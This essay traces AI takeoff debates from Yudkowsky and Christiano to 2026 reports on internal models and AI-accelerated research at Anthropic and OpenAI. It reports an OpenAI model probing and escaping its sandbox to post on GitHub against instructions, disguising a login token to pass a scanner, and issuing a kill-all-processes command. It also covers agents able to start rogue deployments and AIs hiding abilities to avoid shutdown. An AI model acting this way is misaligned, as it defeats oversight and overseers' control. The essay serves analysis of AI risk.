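By 2021 Yudkowsky's forecast had moved some way toward Hibbard's. If AGI arrived in a world much like the present one, he expected DeepMind to build it first and another organisation to follow about a year later, unless somebody stole the code sooner. The "home hobbyists" would get it a couple of years after that.

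## Why did most of the field come to expect gradual, public AI?

GPT-3 made it hard to believe that a few people could build AGI on ordinary computers, but it didn't settle whether the last steps would be sudden. Many people in AI safety still came to expect gradual progress. They had an economic argument from 2018, and from 2020 onward they saw OpenAI release one model after another to the public.

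"Gradual" can mean that progress is continuous, slow, or visible to the public. An AI whose score on some measure doubled every week would improve continuously, but its score would be about a thousand times higher after ten weeks. A field that made one leap every thirty years would be slow but not continuous. DeepMind's staff could follow their progress in Go step by step, while everyone else saw a single large jump.

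People also used "slow takeoff" to mean different things, which added to the confusion. According to AI Impacts' summary, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when he began arguing for gradual progress, used "slow" for a takeoff that might last only a few years. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that he really meant "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff might well come sooner. Christiano would have agreed with the second point, since he wrote that a slow takeoff seemed to mean AI having a larger impact on the world, sooner.

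### Christiano's doubling test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a test that did not depend on how AGI is defined. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and similarly that it would double in eight years before it doubled in two. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%.

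Christiano expected gradual progress for two reasons. A worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first. And a slightly worse AGI would be almost as valuable as AGI itself. For example, before an AI could do all the work of a research department, another would do half of it with human help, and companies would pay a great deal for that. Christiano thought the gap between an AI that could produce 50% annual growth and one that could produce 100% was likely to be years. He therefore expected the world to have changed radically before AGI arrived.

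Past economic growth mostly fits the test. AI Impacts looked for doublings of world output that did not follow a doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Nobody has good economic figures for either period, so these exceptions may not be real. But people did all the work behind past growth, so the record is a weaker guide to an economy in which machines do the research.

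Christiano considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the rule that a worse version of a technology comes first. He thought the best argument against his view was an old one, that a slightly worse AGI might be like a chimpanzee and nearly useless, in which case takeoff would be fast. He answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities, whereas AI companies would select for usefulness all along. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Its sales would leap once it opened one, but few profit-seeking companies would neglect sales for so long.

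Christiano accepted that AI would help to improve AI. He expected an AI that was mediocre at this to come before one that was great at it. In 2021 he described how it might go. First, AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast. Another six months might pass before it doubles the speed again, then three months, and so on. The total time after the first doubling is

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

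Each step follows smoothly from the one before, but in theory research becomes infinitely fast within a year. A shortage of chips or something else would presumably prevent that in practice, but Christiano's takeoff could still end nearly as abruptly as Yudkowsky's. The main difference is that people would have a year or more of warning, during which AI would be visibly speeding up research. Even so, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

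### The debate of September 2021

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky worked through Christiano's essay in an online chat, and Christiano joined him that evening. Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He said that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly at all, rather than flying 80% slower.

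He made the same point with Fermi's pile, where a tiny rise in k, the neutron multiplication factor, had made the chain reaction self-sustaining. He agreed that an AI that was mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it, but thought the gap might be only a month, or an hour.

Yudkowsky also thought world output was the wrong thing to watch. He expected it to grow by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He argued that the need for approval slows much of the economy. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but getting approval to sell it takes much longer, so an AI that designed vaccines in an hour would hardly affect output. An AI might also hide its abilities if it expected people to switch it off. Its abilities could then grow smoothly without the public noticing until the end.

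Christiano based much of his answer on spending. He estimated that roughly $10 billion a year went to AI research and $100 billion to hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions before AGI. With so many rich competitors, he argued, somebody would already have tried the easy improvements. Yudkowsky replied that the money could go to the wrong methods. One group might spend $1 billion on the method that led to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, just as the Wright brothers had succeeded while the world was spending far more on other ways to travel.

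Christiano replied that if one system could "foom" in a day, an earlier one could probably have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have gone first. This argument works only if somebody uses the earlier system for AI research. Christiano acknowledged this, and thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to let AI speed up the research, or were unable to, and then one day changed course.

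Events have since supported Christiano's view of investment. Yudkowsky said that investment on the scale Christiano imagined sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model, and companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centers. But Christiano also expected competition to erode Nvidia's large markup on its chips. In the boom after ChatGPT, Nvidia kept its lead and became, for a time, the most valuable company in the world. Evidently a leader can stay ahead for years even when many rich rivals want to catch up.

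The two men struggled to find a prediction they disagreed about that could be tested before the end of the world. Some months later they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought it somewhat more likely than Christiano did that an AI would soon win a gold medal there, though neither expected it. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which is mild evidence for Yudkowsky. The more important test is still open, because world output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, let alone within a single year.

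The debate did not persuade its readers to expect gradual progress. According to Alexander, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Christiano's prediction a 69% chance, about four percentage points lower than before the debate. In an informal reader survey, where 1 meant strong agreement with Christiano and 9 with Yudkowsky, the median moved from 5 to 7. If most of the field later came to expect gradual progress, the debate was probably not the main reason.

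### Releasing a model a piece at a time

OpenAI's habit of releasing weaker models before stronger ones began with GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model for fear of misuse. It published a small version first, then larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. One AI publication wrote an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model.

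OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers. From June 2020, selected users could send it text over the internet and get a continuation back, and OpenAI later charged by the amount of text. The company could see how customers used the model and cut off anyone who misused it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi calls this closed iterative deployment. He thinks a company can responsibly move much faster this way than by publishing a model for anyone to download, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

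OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, letting anyone try such a model by typing into a web page. People who had never read an argument about takeoff could now see what AI could do and watch it improve, which is a large part of what "public" means in the new expectation.

OpenAI gave its reasons three months later, in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023). It wanted to deploy less powerful systems first so that people would less often have only "one shot to get it right". It argued that a gradual transition would give governments time to make rules and let people decide what they wanted while the stakes were fairly low. Karnofsky had told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he hoped for many chances to test AIs along the way, and a similar view was now the policy of a leading developer.

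In the document, OpenAI also argued for starting early. If companies waited while chips became cheaper and more plentiful, whoever then found the right method could scale it up at once. OpenAI thought AGI would arrive more smoothly if people built it before so much unused hardware accumulated. The argument is coherent, but it is also very convenient for a company that wanted to build AGI soon. It assumes that hardware supply mainly determines the speed of takeoff. If the technology itself allows a sudden jump, starting early would only make that jump happen sooner.

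In its 2023 document, OpenAI expected AGI to be one point on a continuum, but it also thought that an AI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. Even a transition that began slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages". The document is closer to the old expectation on this point than it is usually thought to be.

Releasing a weaker model to the public can reveal only the faults that model already has. A long record of satisfied customers would not have exposed the real goal of the smile-making AI that Yudkowsky described in 2013. But release did reveal many things that no theorist could have worked out in advance, such as how people try to misuse a model.

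### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, describes how the company changed its mind. It used to view the development of AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one in a series of steadily more useful systems. Under the old view, a developer could only practice for that moment by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, and OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example. The company now believed that developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one.

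Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and been closely involved in the discussions about GPT-2's release, objected that this rewrote the model's history. He wrote that the company had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He said that no part of this approach had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

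Brundage has the stronger argument. A staged release makes more sense as a way to find out how people use a model than as preparation for a single sudden moment. He was also unlikely to have expected sudden jumps, since he had argued in 2016 that AlphaGo was less of a surprise than people claimed. Some of his colleagues may have thought differently, and OpenAI may have been describing them, but it cited no document from 2019 that gave a discontinuous AGI as the reason for the staged release.

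He was more worried about what the new history would be used to justify. Nolan quotes his fear that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that treats concerns as alarmist and requires overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company holds anything back. Zvi had a similar complaint. Nobody in 2019 knew what GPT-2 would do once anyone could download it. It turned out to do very little, but he thought the purpose of a staged release was to learn this while OpenAI could still stop.

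The passage about GPT-2 exists in two wordings. The one Zvi quoted describes the old approach as treating systems with caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". In the other, "safety lessons come from" treating them with outsized caution. The second reflects better on the people who made the decision, since it presents their caution as a way to learn.

Critics also questioned the assumption that AI progress would be continuous. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one release to the next. Zvi thought there had already been several jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. He expected the most important jumps to be the ones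 where existing safety methods stopped working.

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn, while people who expected a sudden leap saw it as a danger. Zvi found this too simple. In his view, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of spending on AI and turned OpenAI into a product company, which even someone who expected smooth progress could regret.

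The company said, however, that it might one day limit a model to trusted users or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed. A company that did this could keep its strongest models to itself while its progress remained continuous.

### Sutskever's straight shot

Safe Superintelligence came closer to the old plan than any other prominent laboratory. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, then co-founded the company. It proposed to take a "straight shot" to superintelligence and sell nothing before it got there. Like the Singularity Institute in 2000, it was a small private team with one goal. But it had raised $3 billion by November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), and outsiders knew little else about it.

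In that interview, published as Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever moved toward incremental release. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he said that gradual release would be part of any plan, even for a company taking a straight shot. Paul Roetzer, who runs the institute, saw this as a hedge on the original promise of Sutskever's company and a step toward OpenAI's approach.

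The move is real but smaller than it sounds. Releasing a finished superintelligence gradually is quite different from releasing a series of weaker systems on the way to it, because the public would get some time to adapt but no warning while the company was building it. Sutskever went further when he said that he had come to put more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. He also thought that the age of scaling had ended and a new age of research was beginning, in which a company like his, with ideas and no products, might still have a chance.

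### Rules for developers that governments can find

Whether AI progress is sudden or gradual affects what people should do now. Alexander explains that if takeoff is sudden, the safety theory has to be ready in advance, and whoever builds the first AI controls what happens. If it is gradual, there is more time to test weaker systems and persuade governments, but no single group is in charge. People who expect gradual progress therefore have more reason to work on company and government policy. Some of them find a gradual takeoff no more comforting, since a plan made for today's world may be useless once AI has changed it.

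Large models need a great deal of compute, which is useful to regulators. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. That October, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a requirement that lapsed when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as testing it for dangers and reporting serious incidents.

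The European threshold is about 32 times the compute used to train GPT-3 and a fiftieth of that used to train Grok 4. A processor performing ten billion operations a second would need about 32 million years to reach it. A company would run thousands of specialized chips for weeks, which takes money, electricity and a data center. It would buy the chips and power from others, so a government could look for evidence of the training run in several places.

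In 2003, Hibbard had similarly proposed regulating any learning machine that could perform perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second. His rule was based on a machine's speed, while the newer ones count the total operations used in training. A machine running at 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach the European threshold. Both approaches rest on the assumption that dangerous AI requires unusual hardware.

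A team in a basement would never have to report anything under such rules. The rules make sense only if the developers who matter are few, large and visible. They also need regular revision, because chips get cheaper and methods improve. At the chip price and efficiency assumed earlier for Grok 4, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, so a well-funded start-up can already afford to exceed the reporting threshold. A better method might also produce a dangerous model with a training run below the threshold.

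### Converts or newcomers?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that over 95% of the AI safety field now assumes a smooth path from today's language models to much more powerful AI. He reports that most researchers consider the old scenario anywhere from extremely unlikely to already refuted. Byrnes disagrees with them and has no obvious reason to exaggerate their numbers, but his estimate is a personal impression, not a survey result.

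A change this large could have happened without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a field has 100 people and half of them expect a small team to cause a sudden takeoff. If 900 people join and none share that expectation, the proportion who hold it falls to 5%. The real numbers are unknown, but the field grew a great deal after ChatGPT, and many of the people who joined had language models to study from the start.

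*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, which are the best evidence of what people in the field think. Seven of the experts expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Seven is a majority of those who answered, but well short of a consensus. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so the sample may exaggerate dissent. On the other hand, nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample lacks the people most likely to defend the older view.

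On speed, the interviews are evidence against a general expectation of gradual AI. Four of the experts thought a hard takeoff likely and only one thought it unlikely. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thought it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to "superhuman AI systems running amok" in under a month. These experts thought the critical moment would come when AI could do AI research.

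This is compatible with Byrnes's estimate if the two describe different stages. A researcher can expect smooth, public progress from today's language models to an AI that does research, and then a very fast takeoff. Such a researcher no longer thinks an unknown team could go from an unimpressive program to superintelligence in one step. The field may therefore have changed its mind much more about who will build AGI, and from what, than about how quickly the last stage will go.

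Some people changed their views because of what they saw. Alex Turner told McLean that language models had turned out to be quite good at understanding what a user wanted, so many assumptions behind the usual story of an AI takeover no longer held. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's old theoretical work as the best anyone could do when there were no capable general models to experiment on, but he now thought all the best work was empirical. Nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

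Conformity may also explain part of the shift. Four of the experts thought many people in AI safety adopted the views of a few leading figures without thinking enough for themselves. Daniel Filan recalled that not long before, many had expected the first AGI to look like AlphaGo, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. He suspected that AGI would differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo.

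Some researchers work on language models without being sure that these models will lead to AGI. Two of the seven who expected AGI to resemble language models said that people should focus on this possibility regardless of how likely it was, because they could study today's systems but not one that nobody had invented. This is a sensible way to choose a research project, but the number of people working on language models therefore overstates how many are confident that they will lead to AGI.

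## Are private development and self-improvement returning inside the large labs?

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them to customers, and some are never released. This internal deployment matters more as models get better at AI research, because a lab can use its best private model to help build the next one. Most of the field had come to expect gradual, public progress, but by 2026 the public was seeing that progress only after a delay.

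### Models the public could not use

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2026 the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest Claude model. In April, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software, in a program called Project Glasswing, but kept it from the public because it was so good at hacking. Within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious security flaws.

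Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much the model helped people find them. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's researchers had therefore worked with a model of this class for at least ten weeks before the public could. That delay is short, and Anthropic had announced that its model existed, which a team in a basement would not have done.

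Anthropic also had a model that it did not release at all, called Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz highlights a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. On a broader index of ability, it was only about a month's progress ahead. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for AI research and put little effort into its general skills, though the company might also have thought it dangerous or feared that it would help rivals. If he is right, people who judge a lab by its products could miss the ability that matters most for takeoff.

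### What went wrong inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a private model that could work on one problem for days or weeks. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. While a limited number of staff were using the model, it behaved in ways OpenAI had not expected from its tests.

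In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest rules asked for them on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its method on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. The next six records, including one set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, all cited the method.

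At the 2011 debate, an audience member pointed out that a single key idea is easy to leak. In this case, the lab's own program revealed an idea, and a rival company's program used it.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token in its code. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while the code was running. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

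OpenAI cut off access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the old tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, including a command to kill every process the model could on a machine, which timed out before it ran. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

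OpenAI presented this as a success for iterative deployment, with some justification. Karnofsky had hoped in 2013 that AIs would fail in small, correctable ways before they became very powerful, and this one did. But only OpenAI's staff could learn from the failures as they happened, while everyone else found out when the company chose to tell them.

### What outsiders may see and publish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had more access to the labs' private work than most outsiders. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and learned some private details of how staff used them. The *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue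 deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions from the report, except where it marked the removal.

Evaluators can also criticise a company that gives them access. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. METR thought a staff survey Anthropic had relied on was too small and coarse to provide much evidence.

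METR then looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

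Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The evaluators could say that material had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it, but they could not show the material itself. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions.

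Anthropic explained that the redacted material could speed up other AI developers. The Singularity Institute gave much the same reason for secrecy in 2011, but the reason is stronger in Anthropic's case because Anthropic knows how to build very capable models. Still, the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) gives an example of what a public report can leave out. The public version of Anthropic's August report described a large speedup from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's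 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The basement expectation also involved a program that rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, specified in 2003, could change its code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

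Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, never changed. The agent could edit only the program around the model. At first that program had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of all earlier agents. It favors those with high scores and few offspring, but can pick any of them. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent then takes a coding test of 10 tasks, followed by 50 more if it passes. It enters the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Two of the steps that led to the best agent lowered the score at first, so a system that kept only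 improvements would not have found that agent.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A sensible programmer might have made the same changes. The agent added tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single piece of text. It also began to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

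Zhang and colleagues ran another version in which the original agent did all the rewriting, so better agents never improved their successors. Its gains soon tapered off. This is fairly direct evidence for the central loop of a seed AI. The full version's gains also carried over to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

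Swapping in a newer model raised the best agent's score by almost ten points, but the Darwin Gödel Machine could not make a newer model itself. It also could not change the procedure that chose parents and kept the archive. Zhang and colleagues imagined a version that would rewrite its own training program, but left this for later because training takes so much computing. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in language model fees, and the result was still behind the best commercial agents. It is unknown whether a longer run would have caught up.

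In these respects the system resembled Lenat's Eurisko, which could not rework its overall design either. Researchers have since loosened some of the restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions a successor called Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide the search.

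### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system edits programs, including some that help to train the models it runs on, but it does not edit its own code. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how one Gemini model quickly suggests many changes to a program, while a stronger one adds more careful suggestions. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The system stores the results and includes the more promising programs in its next requests to the models.

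Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also simplified a circuit in an upcoming version of Google's AI chip. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

The result closest to self-improvement was a 23% speedup of a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. These two figures show roughly how much of the training time the routine took up:

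share of training time × (1 − 1/1.23) = 1%, so the share is about 5%

Even if AlphaEvolve had made the routine infinitely fast, it would have saved only about 5% of training time. That is worth a lot of money to Google, but it is not the start of runaway self-improvement. To speed up training greatly, a system like this would have to improve many routines or find a different training method.

AlphaEvolve also needs people to set its goals. The user describes the problem, supplies a starting program and usually provides the evaluator too, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. Google DeepMind wrote that it could set up most of the mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which goals would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both can be true,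 since many scientific problems lack the clear measure of success that a tidy geometry problem has.

### How much AI speeds up research

A looser kind of self-improvement has gone further at the large labs. Staff use AI to write code, run experiments and analyze results, and some of this work goes into the next model. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

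Anthropic itself said that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The researchers it polled in March gave a median estimate of four times their output without AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that with a true fourfold speedup, the company would be just as well off if it lost all its AI tools but every technical employee could do four hours of work in one. Redwood thought such a speedup very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times the code implied that researchers were more than twice as productive, but he assumed the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

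Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. For example, Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Claude is weaker at deciding what to do. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choices. In 64% of cases, it preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models could often improve on a researcher's mistake,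 but following their suggestions would also have made many good decisions worse.

METR tried to measure the effect on the models themselves. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

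METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates of the acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how well these reflected broader abilities. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

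Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress. When internal models, which the public can't use, are included, the scores show a lasting acceleration. This didn't surprise Mowshowitz, but it did surprise others. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. As with AlphaGo, people inside the company had seen steps that outsiders hadn't.

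### Two labs, two answers

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but had not worked on its assessment or seen the redacted parts. She thought, based on the published version, that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

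On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. But Anthropic's evaluator, METR, based its estimate on observation, so the two still seem to disagree about whether the acceleration has already happened.

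Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speedup in its own work a few weeks earlier, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

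In an interview on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He meant AI helping to build its successors, not a program rewriting itself alone.

His remark may be consistent with the October finding. If improvements get harder to find, a lab may need increasing help from AI just to maintain its rate of progress, so AI could be responsible for much of the gain without speeding up progress. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, or the chief may have been speaking more loosely than the people who did the measuring. Only one of the two labs has measured a speedup, which is not enough to show that the loop speeds up progress wherever people use it.

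### Why the loop is still slow

Nobody expected a seed AI to need a company once it had started improving itself, but self-improvement at a large lab depends on staff to choose the projects, experiments that take time, and data centers full of chips.

| | What it improves | What it can't change | What decides whether a change is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI, as planned | Its own code and design | Its hardware, at first | The programmers' measures early on, later its own judgment |
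| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and working methods | The language model and the search procedure | Coding tests |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people give it | The goal it works toward | An automatic evaluator, usually from the user |
| A large lab using AI | Training methods, code and the next model | The supply of chips in the short run | Experiments, and people's judgment of them |

Cotra's essay contains a simple calculation of how much the rest of the lab slows AI down. Models improve because companies find better algorithms and because they use more compute. Suppose that each normally provides half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

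3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2

To find better algorithms, researchers need experiments, which use compute too. If their own work and the experiments matter equally, then

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research work × compute for experiments)

With no extra compute for experiments, researchers must do nine times as much work to make algorithms improve three times as fast, and still more as the easy ideas run out. Cotra guessed, with large uncertainty, that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. Under these assumptions, AI that makes researchers ten times as fast only doubles the rate at which AI models improve.

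At Anthropic, Claude produced code faster than people could review it, and staff had far more ideas than they could pursue. Chips and electricity could be harder limits. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says few people now think an AI could plausibly reach superintelligence literally overnight, because experiments and training runs take time.

### Why it might not stay slow

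Research could speed up greatly even if people remained a bottleneck. If people kept only 5% of the work and AI did everything else instantly, research could go up to twenty times as fast. People might not keep even that 5%. Anthropic suggested that "research taste", the sense of which problems and results matter, might be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. It also argued that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. The company has an obvious interest in believing this, but the argument is reasonable. Its April project on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one gives the argument some support. Claude agents designed all the experiments and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two researchers in about a week. However, people had chosen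 the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the central uncertainty is whether doubling a lab's research effort, without adding chips, would at least double the quality of its algorithms. If so, the lab can run twice as much AI research on the same chips, double the quality again, and continue until it reaches some other limit. This is roughly the question of whether Yudkowsky's k, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, is at least 1. Estimates from past research are consistent with either answer.

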